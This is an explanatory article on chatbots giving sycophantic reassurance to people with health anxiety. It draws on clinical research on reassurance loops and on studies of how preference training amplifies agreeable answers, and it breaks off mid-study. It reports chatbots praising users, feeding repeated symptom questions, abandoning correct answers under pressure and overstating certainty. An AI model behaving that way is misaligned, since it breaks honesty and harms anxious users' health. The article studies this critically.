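# Sycophantic reassurance and repeated health questions in chatbots

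## What is reassurance seeking, and what does it look like with a chatbot?

Reassurance seeking means asking others to confirm that a feared outcome is not happening or will not happen. For example, someone might ask a doctor whether a mole looks suspicious, or a parent might ring a nurse about a child's fever. One good answer usually settles the matter. Clinicians call reassurance seeking excessive when the person keeps asking after getting the answer. People have long sought reassurance from partners, relatives and doctors, and many now also ask chatbots such as ChatGPT, which reply at any hour and as often as anyone asks. These conversations can combine the clinical problem with one that AI researchers call sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or please the user even when this makes its answers less accurate or works against the user's interests.

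### The case of George Mallon

Preliminary blood results from a routine physical suggested that George Mallon, a 46-year-old man in Liverpool, England, might have blood cancer. While he waited for the further tests needed to find out, he opened ChatGPT. The journalist Sage Lazzaro told his story in *The ChatGPT Symptom Spiral*, published in The Atlantic in April 2026 and reposted in full by the news site HEAL Security.

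For nearly two weeks Mallon spent hours each day discussing the possible diagnosis with the chatbot. He put the total for one 10-day stretch at more than 100 hours, a rough estimate from memory, as no one has published a log. The follow-up tests showed that he did not have cancer, but for months he kept asking ChatGPT about every sensation in his body. He became convinced that he had a different cancer, or multiple sclerosis, or ALS (a fatal disease of the nerves that control the muscles). He saw several specialists and had MRI scans of his head, neck and spine.

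The 100 hours came before the all-clear, when Mallon had a real and open question that no chatbot could have answered. Only the months afterwards fit the definition of excessive reassurance seeking. During those months, he feared different illnesses but kept asking the same underlying question (is something seriously wrong with me?).

Mallon told Lazzaro that he thinks the cancer scare and ChatGPT together caused his health anxiety, and he blames the chatbot for keeping it going. One man's account can't separate those two causes, since a cancer scare may be enough to start months of worry. It does show that the pattern can become harmful and hard to stop. Mallon stopped with the help of a mental-health coach and anxiety medication, and described himself as "seven months sober" from talking to the chatbot about symptoms. A few months later, he told Lazzaro that he had briefly relapsed.

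### Some terms

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are general-purpose chatbots. Each runs on a language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to produce a plausible continuation of whatever text it receives. In-Mind's *Benefits and risks of asking AI for health advice* distinguishes them from applications built specifically for health care and emotional support, such as Wysa. Mallon was using a general-purpose chatbot.

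A turn is one message from the user together with the model's reply, and a multi-turn conversation has several turns. The context window is the text, including earlier turns, that a model can take into account when it writes a reply. If someone asks the same question twice in one conversation, ten minutes apart, the first question and its answer will normally still be in the context window. The model can then take the repetition into account, although it may not do so.

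Sycophancy, as defined above, covers replies that are inaccurate, such as praise for a bad business plan, and replies that harm the user's interests. A reply can be entirely true and still leave the user worse off, and repeated health questions tend to raise this harder case. A common explanation for sycophancy is that developers train models towards answers that people prefer, and people often prefer agreement.

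Reassurance is a statement that lowers someone's worry about a feared outcome. It can be useful, as when a doctor tells a patient that a lump is a harmless cyst, but for some people it leads to problems afterwards. Health anxiety is persistent, distressing worry about having or getting a serious illness. Lazzaro writes that experts believe it may affect upwards of 12 percent of the population, though she does not name a study. Obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) involves unwanted intrusive thoughts and repeated acts that briefly relieve the distress. Hand-washing is a familiar example of these acts, and asking for reassurance can be another. Health anxiety often works in a similar way, with a frightening thought followed by checking or asking, although many people with either condition do not have the other.

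In a reassurance loop, a worried person asks a question, feels brief relief at the answer, then starts to doubt again and repeats the question. Divya Saini, a psychiatry resident, and Natasha Bailen, a clinical psychologist, both at Massachusetts General Hospital, describe this loop in *Your chatbot isn't a therapist*, an essay that The Straits Times carried from The New York Times. A person worried about a symptom gets a calm, plausible answer each time they ask a chatbot, which eases the anxiety for a while but strengthens the urge to ask again.

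### What a chatbot changes

People sought reassurance from family members, and later from search engines, before chatbots existed. Saini and Bailen think the main difference between family and chatbots is that family members lose patience. A partner who hears the same fear every evening will eventually get frustrated, which hurts the anxious person but, in their view, also pushes many people towards professional help. Chatbots don't get frustrated, so their users don't get that push. Lisa Levine, a psychologist who treats health anxiety, told Lazzaro that chatbot answers are more reinforcing than Googling because they are so immediate and personalised. Both claims rest on clinical experience and not on a measured comparison, but they are specific enough to test.

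Lazzaro, who has had health anxiety herself, also tested ChatGPT. She instructed it to restrict how much she could talk to it about health worries, then reported a fictional pain in her right side. It mentioned the restriction and suggested relaxation techniques, then listed possible causes of increasing severity, with risk factors, survival rates and what to expect in an emergency room. When she asked about the same thing an hour later, and on several days in a row, it answered each time. It also praised her for asking ("That's a good and very reasonable question"). In one exchange where she kept asking worried questions, every reply ended with an invitation to continue, such as an offer to draw up a checklist of things to monitor.

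This was an informal test by one reporter with an invented symptom, and her article does not identify the model version. OpenAI did not respond to her request for comment. Still, Lazzaro got comfort, compliments and alarming detail in the same conversation, which suggests that a chatbot in this situation can alarm users as well as soothe them. Mallon similarly described his own experience as a "crazy Ferris wheel of emotion and fear".

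### How many people ask chatbots about health

More than 300 million people bring health-related questions to ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (July 2026). In January, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* put the number at over 230 million, based on the company's own analysis of de-identified conversations. *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026), which OpenAI published the same month, implies a slightly lower number. It reports that one in four of more than 800 million regular users ask about healthcare in a given week, or a little over 200 million people, and that more than 40 million ask every day. The two January figures probably differ because the higher one covers "health and wellness" and the lower one covers healthcare.

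These are a company's figures about its own product, and outsiders cannot check them. The category is also broad and includes close to two million messages a week about health insurance. But independent polls also suggest that many people in the United States use chatbots for health information. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, found in March that 32% of adults had turned to AI chatbots for health information in the past year. About 29% had asked about physical health and 16% about mental health. In June, another KFF (2026) poll found that 29% used AI tools for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier.

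OpenAI executives stress that ChatGPT is not intended for diagnosis or treatment, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. But some Americans use chatbots to diagnose themselves, and others to learn more about lab results, according to Yam (2026), *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, a Pew Research Center report. Lab results can easily lead into a loop like Mallon's. Scientific American notes that patients can now often read their results online before they have spoken to a doctor, and that a chatbot may then calm an unfounded fear or heighten the anxiety.

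Timing may also play a part. OpenAI reports that seven in ten health conversations in the United States take place outside clinic hours, which it defines as 8am to 5pm. A large share is unsurprising because those hours leave out 15 of every 24, but most of these conversations still happen when the user could not easily call a clinic instead.

None of these figures measures repeated questions. A person who asks forty times about a headache adds one to the weekly total, the same as a person who asks once about a rash. Pew's finding that nearly all users of chatbots for health find the information helpful does not rule out reassurance loops, since someone in one may well find each answer helpful for an hour. The closest thing to a count is a Talker Research survey for MD Live, a telehealth company, reported in Independent en Español's *¿Qué le preguntan los estadounidenses a la IA sobre su salud?*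 In it, 53% had reworded a health question because they did not like the first answer, and 30% gave peace of mind as a reason for using AI. MD Live sells access to doctors, so it has an interest in the result. Rewording a question is also different from being unable to stop asking it. The poll suggests that asking again is common but does not show how often anxiety is the reason.

### Six questions in one evening

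Suppose a person has had headaches for some weeks. A doctor takes a history, examines them, finds nothing abnormal and diagnoses a tension-type headache, a common and harmless kind that typically feels like a tight band around the head. That evening the person describes all this to a chatbot and asks, "Are you sure it isn't a brain tumour?" The chatbot correctly answers that a tumour is very unlikely given the normal examination, and that certain new symptoms would be a reason to go back to the doctor. Twenty minutes later the person asks again. By bedtime they have asked six times, in the same words and with no new symptoms.

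The sixth reply can go wrong in more than one way, and it may not go wrong at all.

| What the model does | What the sixth reply amounts to | Is it sycophancy? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the correct answer | A tumour is very unlikely, and these are the symptoms to watch for | Depends on why the person is asking |
| Abandons the correct answer | A tumour is a real possibility after all, and the person should press for a scan | Yes, if the model is giving way to pressure |
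| Gives more certainty than the facts allow | It is definitely not a tumour | Yes |

Abandoning the answer is sycophancy because the reply has changed to match the user's doubt, although nothing about the headache has changed between the first question and the sixth. A single changed answer does not prove that the pressure caused it, since language models' replies also vary somewhat by chance. If the user had added at the fifth question that they had just had a seizure, a different answer would have been right. The fault is changing the answer without a reason, which can also happen when a model rightly tells someone to see a doctor and then backs down because the user insists that nothing is wrong.

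Overstating certainty is easier to miss, because the person almost certainly has no tumour and a chatbot that says "definitely not" will most likely be right. But the person is asking the chatbot to be sure, and no one can be sure from a normal examination. "Definitely not" gives the person the answer they want but overstates the evidence. If a chatbot says it to everyone who describes a headache like this, it will eventually say it to someone who does have a tumour. That would be false reassurance, which means telling someone that a problem is harmless when it needs care.

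A model may give the same correct answer six times, but whether this serves the person's interests depends on why they keep asking, which the wording of the question doesn't reveal. They may not have understood what "tension-type" means, may have lost track of which symptoms to watch for, or may want to get the explanation straight before passing it on to a worried spouse. In these cases, a good doctor would patiently answer again. But if the person understood the first time and is asking because the relief has worn off, the sixth answer will relieve them only temporarily, as the first five did, and they will probably ask a seventh time.

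Saini and Bailen make much the same distinction, between a conversation that clarifies something new and one that deepens a loop. They leave it to users to notice which one they are in. That is a lot to ask of someone who is frightened, and they acknowledge that people find these patterns hard to recognise in themselves.

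## Why does reassurance wear off?

The person with the headaches got a correct answer the first time they asked, and felt better for about twenty minutes. Psychologists studied this pattern in clinics and families long before anyone could ask a chatbot. Their main explanation, which is cognitive-behavioural, traces how a person interprets a sensation and how their response affects what they think next. In *Morbid preoccupations, health anxiety and reassurance*, Salkovskis and Warwick (1986) applied this approach to what doctors then called hypochondriasis, and suggested that asking for reassurance and checking the body help keep health anxiety going.

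### One round of the loop

Suppose the person feels tightness around their head again one evening. Someone else with the same diagnosis might recognise it as a tension headache and carry on, but this person is frightened that the doctor may have missed something. They ask the chatbot whether it could be a tumour, read that this is very unlikely, and feel less afraid.

The drop in anxiety that follows reassurance makes people more likely to ask again. This is negative reinforcement, in which a behaviour becomes more frequent because it removes something unpleasant. A similar process can affect whoever gives the reassurance. Lucock, Morley and colleagues (1997), in *Responses of consecutive patients to reassurance after gastroscopy*, point out that a doctor who sees a patient relax will tend to believe that reassurance works, and that a hospital specialist who never sees the patient again may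 not learn otherwise.

Negative reinforcement explains why the person asks again when the doubt comes back, but not why the doubt comes back. One explanation is that reassurance has an emotional part and a cognitive part. *Reassurance After Diagnostic Testing With a Low Pretest Probability of Serious Disease* (Rolfe and Burton, 2013) takes this distinction from earlier psychological research. The emotional part is a quick sense of relief. The cognitive part is a change in what the person believes about the symptom, and lasting benefit depends on it. In the headache example, the chatbot's answer has brought relief, but the person still treats a tight head as a possible sign of a tumour, so when their head tightens again at twenty past nine, they are about as frightened as they were at nine.

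Reassurance also wears off because the evidence can show only that a disaster is very unlikely. A person who can't bear even a small chance of one will still see the question as unsettled. Psychologists call this difficulty intolerance of uncertainty. Asking again then seems like a sensible way to remove the remaining doubt.

In *The role of reassurance seeking in obsessive compulsive disorder*, Haciomeroglu (2020) used questionnaires to look for this link. Among 53 people with OCD, those with stronger unhelpful beliefs about certainty, responsibility and the control of thoughts tended to seek reassurance from more sources and listen to it more carefully. These are correlations between answers people gave at one time, and Haciomeroglu notes that reassurance seeking may itself make OCD symptoms worse, so the influence could run both ways.

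Asking is also a safety behaviour, something a person does to prevent a feared outcome or reduce fear. Psychology Tools' *Cognitive Behavioral Model Of Health Anxiety* lists others, including repeated medical consultations, checking the body and avoiding hospitals. A safety behaviour can stop someone learning that the fear was unfounded. Suppose the person believes that unless they ask, the worry will grow until they can't cope. They can only test this by not asking. If they ask after twenty minutes, they never find out, and they will probably credit the answer when they calm down. If they wait for an evening, they can learn that they are able to live with not knowing, even though waiting can't rule out a tumour.

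Haciomeroglu explains that Salkovskis and another psychologist, Stanley Rachman, saw a close resemblance between reassurance seeking and compulsive checking. Someone who asks "did I lock the door?" for the fifth time is doing much the same thing as someone who goes back to try the handle. But asking involves another person, who takes on part of the responsibility. Someone who has told a doctor about every headache may feel that a missed tumour would not be their fault alone.

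### What people say about asking

For *Why Do People with OCD and Health Anxiety Seek Reassurance Excessively?* (2017), Halldorsson and Salkovskis interviewed ten people with OCD and ten with health anxiety for about 90 minutes each. All of them sought reassurance excessively, and eight in each group did so every day. Both groups consistently described the relief as short-lived. One woman with health anxiety said she felt relieved at the doctor's, but very often thought of something else she should have asked as soon as she left the consulting room, so she had to make another appointment.

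Some requests for reassurance were well disguised. When one woman with OCD was unsure whether she had turned off the bathroom taps, she would call someone in to look at a tap that was "doing something really weird". They would see nothing odd, and she could walk away knowing that someone else had seen the taps last, "so it's not my fault". Seven of the ten people with OCD linked their requests for reassurance to responsibility in some way, compared with two of the ten with health anxiety.

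All ten people with OCD said that reassurance typically made them feel better, but only half of those with health anxiety did. Negative reinforcement, the standard account, can't easily explain why someone keeps asking if it brings no relief. An occasional good answer may be enough to keep a person trying, but the interviews can't show whether that is the reason.

Six people with OCD said they asked for reassurance because they needed certainty, but nobody with health anxiety gave that reason. This difference may partly reflect how people worded their answers. One man with health anxiety wanted scans and blood tests so that doctors would tell him he was "actually really healthy", which sounds a lot like wanting to be certain. Still, these interviews give less support for intolerance of uncertainty in health anxiety than in OCD.

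Halldorsson and Salkovskis also asked about support, which they distinguish from reassurance by its purpose. People seek reassurance to feel more certain that they are safe, and they turn to someone who may have information about the threat. They seek support to get encouragement or help coping with distress. "Are you sure it isn't a tumour?" is a request for reassurance, while "I'm frightened about my head again, will you sit with me?" is a request for support.

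Seven of the ten people with health anxiety could not recall seeking support for their health fears. Only one of the ten with OCD had the same difficulty. Five of the seven could not tell support from reassurance and had no examples even after the interviewer defined support and described what it might look like. Halldorsson and Salkovskis write in their abstract that participants with health anxiety did not report seeking support, which slightly overstates a finding that applied to seven of the ten.

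Researchers in one interview study suggest that health fears seem reasonable to the people who have them, and often to their relatives, so checking for the illness seems the obvious thing to do. People with OCD more often recognise that their fear is probably unfounded, which may make it easier to ask for help with the fear itself. This is speculation from a small, all-white sample. The interviews show how people understand their own requests for reassurance, but can't show how those requests affect their anxiety.

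### How long the relief lasts

Lucock and Morley's team measured the relief directly in 50 patients at a hospital in England. Each patient had a gastroscopy, in which a doctor looks inside the stomach with a camera, and the doctor found nothing seriously wrong and told them so. Patients rated how worried they were about their health and how strongly they believed they were ill before the consultation, immediately after the reassurance, and again a day, a week, a month and a year later.

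Nearly all the patients felt reassured at first. The researchers had divided them into thirds by their scores on a health anxiety questionnaire, and worry and belief in illness fell in every group. Within 24 hours, the most anxious third had returned almost to their original levels, and they were still there a year later. The other two groups stayed below their original levels for at least a month. By the end of the year, most of their improvements were no longer statistically significant, although they remained less worried than the most anxious group throughout.

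This is good evidence that relief can be very brief for people with high health anxiety. It is weaker evidence that reassurance harms them, because on average their worry returned to its old level and didn't rise above it. The study had no comparison group of patients who went without reassurance, and some of the first drop in worry may have been relief that the gastroscopy was over. The researchers caution that the sample was small and that they chose some of the analyses after seeing the results.

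Reassurance may wear off partly because of how people hear and remember it. *Biased perception and recall of reassurance in medical patients* (Lucock, White and colleagues, 1998) reports preliminary evidence that people with high health anxiety perceive and remember a doctor's words as less reassuring than the doctor meant. If so, someone told "there's nothing seriously wrong" might remember "he didn't think it was anything too serious".

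For *Reassurance and the anxious cancer patient*, Stark, Kiely and colleagues (2004) recorded consultations with 95 outpatients in Leeds whose breast or testicular cancer was in remission. The patients' anxiety fell after the first consultation but was back at its starting level before the next one. Those with the most health anxiety also brought up more symptoms, an average of 2.3 per consultation compared with 1.3 for the rest.

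Some kinds of reassurance were associated with more anxiety later. Among the most anxious patients, those whose doctors made more unprompted reassuring remarks, such as "you look well", tended to be more anxious by the next appointment. Anxiety also tended to rise over the following week when the doctor had responded to a symptom with a plan, such as ordering tests. But these are correlations, and a patient whose doctor orders tests may have more to worry about.

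Almost all the consultations (97%) contained some reassurance, so Stark's team could not compare patients who got it with patients who didn't. Patients' anxiety fell immediately afterwards, but the size of the fall was unrelated to how much reassurance the doctor gave. Anxiety may have fallen just because people get nervous before a hospital appointment and relax once it is over.

The evidence that reassurance makes anxiety worse is weaker than the evidence that it wears off. Salkovskis and Warwick tested the short- and long-term effects of reassurance experimentally and reported that the results were fully consistent with their account, but they studied only two patients. Experiments of this kind can show what happens in one person, but not how often it happens in others.

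### Whether normal test results reduce worry

A medical test is a more impressive form of reassurance than a doctor's words, so we might expect its effects to last longer. Rolfe and Burton found 14 randomised trials of tests in people whose symptoms were unlikely to mean serious disease. The trials included 3,828 patients in total. Each compared people who had a test at the start, such as an endoscopy for indigestion or an X-ray for back pain, with people who had usual care or treatment without it.

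Only three trials measured worry about illness. One of them, which is close to the running example, offered brain scans to people with chronic daily headaches. Over the longer term, the pooled odds ratio for worry was 0.87 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.39), where 1 means no difference between the groups and a lower number means lower odds of worry with testing. The trials found no clear benefit, but they were too small to rule out a useful reduction in worry or a modest increase. Two other trials measured general anxiety and also found no clear effect.

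Rolfe and Burton think that normal results probably do reassure people, but only briefly. The trials measured worry after weeks or months, so they would have missed relief that lasted only an evening. This is plausible, but one of the two observational studies they cite is the gastroscopy study by Lucock and Morley's team, so it adds little independent support.

The review can't show whether reassurance itself works. Patients who went without a test still saw a doctor, who could explain things and reassure them, so the trials measured only the extra effect of the test. Rolfe and Burton also couldn't determine whether anxious patients responded differently from everyone else, because only one trial had made that comparison.

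However, patients who had a test made somewhat fewer later visits to their doctor when two trials whose results differed sharply from the rest were left out. The effect was small, since doctors would have to test about 16 people with indigestion, or 26 with back pain, to prevent one visit. But it suggests that a normal result can reduce how often people come back, even when questionnaires show no change in their worry.

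### Explanations that last

For most people, one good answer is still useful. In the gastroscopy study, two of the three groups remained less worried a month after a single reassuring conversation. Evidence from a randomised trial suggests that the quality of the explanation also matters.

In *Effect of providing information about normal test results on patients' reassurance*, Petrie, Müller and colleagues (2007) studied 92 people in Auckland who had chest pain and were about to have an exercise stress test, which checks the heart during exercise. One group got the clinic's standard information sheet. A second also got a pamphlet explaining what a normal result would mean. A third got the pamphlet and briefly discussed it with a psychologist, who told them that a normal result would put their risk of coronary artery disease as low as anyone else's. The psychologist added that their pain was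 real even if it did not come from the heart, and that many other causes are less serious.

A month after a normal result, 69% of the discussion group counted as reassured, compared with 40% of the pamphlet group and 35% of the group given standard information. In the discussion group, 17% still reported chest pain, compared with 36% of the standard information group. Petrie's team assigned people to groups at random, so these differences are much better evidence of cause and effect than the correlations in the cancer clinic.

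The researchers counted people as reassured if they scored above the median for the whole sample, so the percentages show that the discussion group did better than the others, not that 69% of people had stopped worrying. Petrie and colleagues also call their trial a proof of principle that needs repeating in a larger sample, and they did not select people with health anxiety, who might have responded differently.

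Their explanation for the result fits the distinction between relief and a change of belief. Many people already have an idea of what is wrong with them by the time they have a test, and a bare "it's normal" is hard to reconcile with it. The conversation gave patients another way to understand their pain before the result arrived. Structured patient education also reassures people with back pain better than usual care, according to a finding by Adrian Traeger and colleagues quoted in The Incidental Economist, a health research blog. The effect on behaviour was again modest, as practitioners had to educate about 17 patients to prevent one later visit to primary care.

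In the headache example, a fuller explanation in the first reply might prevent some of the later questions. There is much less reason to expect that repeating it a sixth time would help, since the person already knows the explanation.

### Why therapists limit repeated answers

The standard psychological treatment for OCD is exposure and response prevention. The patient deliberately faces something that sets off the fear, then refrains from the compulsion that would normally relieve it. Someone afraid of contamination might touch a door handle without washing afterwards. Someone afraid of a brain tumour might read about headaches, or notice their own, without asking anyone about it.

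*The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* (Zaboski, Sugino and King, 2026) describes how researchers now think exposure therapy works. The patient learns a new link between the sensation and safety, which competes with the old link to danger but does not erase it. Patients learn the new link best when what happens differs clearly from what they predicted, and to notice the difference they have to tolerate distress and uncertainty for long enough. An answer partway through removes the uncertainty too early, and the patient may learn only that asking helps.

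Zaboski and colleagues cite meta-analyses showing that this treatment has large effects on OCD. Those effects are for the treatment as a whole, so they don't show how much stopping reassurance contributes. For health anxiety, Salkovskis and Warwick reported that a treatment designed to eliminate reassurance worked rapidly, though this evidence again comes from their two patients.

Clinicians call it accommodation when relatives take part in a person's compulsions, for example by answering the same question every night. It usually starts as kindness, and Zaboski and colleagues think chatbots can end up doing the same. They report that when relatives accommodate, symptoms often worsen and treatment often works less well. It is hard to know which comes first, since relatives probably give in more often to someone who is more unwell.

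Many therapists have therefore told patients to stop asking for reassurance and relatives to stop giving it. Some compare repeated reassurance to a drug. AusDoc's *5 ways to help patients with health anxiety* reports that health anxiety researchers made this comparison in the BMJ.

But simply refusing to answer can increase distress. Everyone Halldorsson and Salkovskis interviewed said they typically became more fearful when they couldn't get reassurance. Most kept asking until they got it, or found someone else to ask. People with OCD also described feeling angry or abandoned. Halldorsson and Salkovskis compare withholding reassurance to turning off the water for someone who washes compulsively. They also cite earlier work by Salkovskis and a colleague in which people with OCD felt better after getting reassurance than after being refused it, although the benefit faded. Zaboski and colleagues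 favour preserving some discomfort and delay, but they also say that an environment that never answers is not the best one.

Cognitive-behavioural therapists give patients information, but try to limit how often they repeat an answer the patient has already understood. The therapist helps the patient weigh two explanations, which Salkovskis calls theory A and theory B. For a person with headaches, theory A might be "I have a brain tumour that nobody has found", and theory B "I have tension headaches and I'm very frightened of brain tumours". The therapist has to explain a good deal as they work through these. A new symptom would also deserve a new medical answer.

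Halldorsson and Salkovskis suggest helping people move from seeking reassurance to seeking support, so that a relative can do something other than answer or refuse. A partner who hears the tumour question for the sixth time could say, "I can see you're scared, let's get through this evening together." Halldorsson and Salkovskis cite a pilot study of couples treatment for OCD in which partners supported patients in ways the patients liked, without reassurance or other accommodation.

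The people with OCD whom Halldorsson and Salkovskis interviewed found support helpful and said that others gave it happily, but they sought it mostly when they felt low or hopeless, and less when they were anxious. The researchers knew of no published treatment for health anxiety that trained partners in a similar way, so nobody had shown that support could replace reassurance for someone frightened about their health.

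## How does training on human preferences favour agreeable answers?

Preference training trains a model to give answers that people, or models used in their place, prefer. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People usually judge an answer soon after reading it, so early relief can mislead developers, just as it misleads a doctor who sees a patient relax and concludes that reassurance works.

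### From comparisons to a trained model

Training on human preferences usually follows two other stages. In pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it on example requests paired with suitable responses, so that it answers people instead of just continuing their text.

Preference training starts with a rater comparing two answers to the same message and picking the better one. Raters may be paid workers or ordinary users, and some developers use another language model as the rater.

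Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score. A common method is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores, r_A and r_B:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

The probability is 50% if the scores are equal and rises towards 100% as A's lead grows. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities match the raters' choices as closely as possible.

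Finally, developers train the language model to write answers that score highly. The reward model is only an approximation of what raters like, and a language model that pursued its scores without limit could end up producing odd text that happens to score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving far from the starting model, and train the language model to maximise:

average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

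The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much the new model's probabilities for its answers differ from the old ones. The number β sets the size of the penalty, so a small β lets the model move further. At the exact optimum:

new probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × exp(r / β)

With only two possible answers, this means the new odds of A over B are the starting odds multiplied by exp((r_A − r_B) / β). Moving a little more probability from B to A gains the difference in reward, but it also adds a penalty that grows the further the odds have already moved. The optimum is where the added reward equals the added penalty.

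### How a small preference grows

Suppose raters see two answers to the person with headaches. The first says that a tumour is very unlikely and lists the symptoms to watch for. The second is more reassuring and leaves out the doubt. If raters prefer the second answer 60% of the time, the odds are 1.5 to 1 and the reward gap is ln(1.5), or about 0.405.

Suppose also that the starting model gives each answer half the time. With β = 0.2, training multiplies the odds of the reassuring answer by exp(0.405 / 0.2), or about 7.6, so the model gives that answer about 88% of the time. With β = 0.1, it does so about 98% of the time. The table also includes two weaker preferences.

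| Raters preferring the reassuring answer | Reward gap | Trained model, β = 1 | Trained model, β = 0.2 | Trained model, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 0.080 | 52% | 60% | 69% |
| 56% | 0.241 | 56% | 77% | 92% |
| 60% | 0.405 | 60% | 88% | 98% |

When β is 1, the trained model gives the reassuring answer as often as raters chose it. A smaller β exaggerates the raters' preference. In the most extreme case in the table, four in ten raters preferred the more cautious answer, but users would see it about one time in fifty.

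This calculation assumes that there are only two possible answers, that raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model, that the reward model has learned the gap exactly, and that training reaches the optimum, which real training only approximates. The result also depends heavily on the even starting odds. If the starting model gave the reassuring answer only 1% of the time, training with β = 0.2 would raise that to about 7%.

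### What raters prefer

The 60% in the example is invented, so it isn't evidence that raters favour agreeable answers. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) provided the first systematic evidence on this in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. Most of the team worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

They began by testing five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants' feedback on a poem, an argument or a maths solution was more positive when the user claimed to like it and more negative when the user claimed to dislike it. If the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer to a factual question, accuracy fell by up to 27%. When the user replied to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", one model, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. Developers have since replaced all five models. The tests also couldn't show what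 caused the behaviour, because every assistant had learned from human feedback and there were none without it for comparison.

To look for a cause, the team examined 15,000 pairs of answers from a dataset in which crowdworkers had chosen the more helpful of two replies. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. The team then used logistic regression to estimate how each feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen when the other features were equal. On pairs that had not been used to fit it, the regression predicted the crowdworkers' choice 71.3% of the time, about as often as a much larger reward model trained on the same data.

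Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features of the answers raters preferred. But no single feature changed the probability that an answer was preferred by more than about six percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful answers. Training can amplify an effect of that size. In the illustration, a 56% preference led the trained model to give the favoured answer 77% of the time at β = 0.2.

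Sharma and colleagues also optimised answers against the reward model that Anthropic had used for Claude 2. Some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. They then made a less sycophantic version of the reward model by having the user in the conversation explicitly ask for truthful answers. Choosing answers with this version gave more truthful results, so the original had been giving higher scores to less truthful answers even when more truthful ones were available.

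However, a rater who picks the agreeable answer may be picking the correct one. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta tried to separate such cases from sycophancy in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026). They used a language model to judge whether each user's claim was valid and how strongly each answer endorsed it. They did this for the crowdworker dataset that Sharma's team had used and for two others: Chatbot Arena, which collects votes from visitors to a public website, and Community Alignment, which collects choices from people in five countries.

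In many pairs, the two answers were equally agreeable. Where they differed, raters chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in the crowdworker data and in Chatbot Arena, and about 52% of the time in Community Alignment (calculated from percentages reported by Bhattacharjee and colleagues). The invented 60% is close to the figure for agreement in general in two of the three datasets. The answers in a pair also differed in other ways, so raters may have had other reasons for their choices.

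The preference for agreement was often strongest when the user was right. When the user was wrong, the datasets differed. For mistaken claims about moral or personal matters, the preferred answer in Chatbot Arena was more likely to be the more agreeable one, by 23 percentage points. In Community Alignment it was more likely to be the less agreeable one, by about 2 points. The results seem to depend a good deal on who the raters are and what the developers ask of them.

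The Meta team argues that these results weaken the simple explanation that models learn to flatter because raters like flattery. They also point out that a dataset full of valid claims could reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model to associate agreement in general with reward. The same could easily happen with reassurance about health. Most headaches are not caused by tumours, so raters who prefer comforting answers to headache questions will usually prefer accurate ones. A model trained on their choices might then reassure people just as readily when the evidence for reassurance is weaker.

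### When optimisation amplifies the preference

Raters' leaning towards agreeable answers affects the trained model only if the reward model picks it up. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out mathematically when this makes sycophancy worse. They define sycophancy narrowly, as endorsing a false belief that the user's message conveys.

When optimisation is weak, the effect of training depends on the rewards for the answers the starting model might give to someone with a false belief. Training makes agreement more common if the answers that agree have a higher average reward than those that correct the user, and less common if they have a lower one.

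Average scores predict the effect of training less reliably when optimisation is strong, because a small β makes the factor exp(r / β) give enormous weight to the highest-scoring answers. Rare agreeable answers with very high scores can then increase sycophancy even if answers that correct the user score better on average. The effect also depends on the starting model, because training changes the probabilities of answers the model could already give. If the model almost never agrees with the false belief, training has little to amplify.

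Shapira and colleagues then checked how often real reward models favour agreement. They used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a correct one. For each question, they had a model write 64 answers endorsing the user's mistake and 64 correcting it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The endorsing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of questions.

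The reward was higher for the correction on most questions, but higher for a falsehood on many. The team had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the model wrote more answers to choose from, sycophancy rose on questions where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. Optimising for reward can therefore make a model more or less honest, depending on what the reward model has learned about that kind of question. In their test, a model was more sycophantic overall after RLHF than before.

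They also suggest that the bias should be greater when the person who asked the question rates the answer. An independent rater is less likely to share a mistaken belief in the question, and people who share it will tend to prefer an answer that repeats it. They did not test this idea. It matters for health because a user who presses thumbs-up on a chatbot's reply is rating an answer to their own question, and a frightened user may value comfort more than an independent rater would.

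They propose lowering the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief, by just enough to stop training from increasing sycophancy. This requires a reliable way to detect such answers, and they have only derived the correction mathematically. It would also not penalise the sixth correct answer about the headache, since "very unlikely" does not endorse anything false.

### Whether users prefer it too

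Developers ask raters to compare answers, while ordinary users just decide whether to trust a chatbot and whether to come back. Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied both of these user decisions in the context of personal advice in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Science, March 2026).

The researchers first compared 11 models with people. On average, the models affirmed what the user had done, or planned to do, 49% more often than humans did. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were wrong in a dispute. They chose only posts where the community had judged the poster to be wrong, so the human approval rate was zero by design. The models approved of the poster's behaviour in 51% of these cases on average.

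Three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States then examined how such approval affects people. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it. In the other, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot over eight turns.

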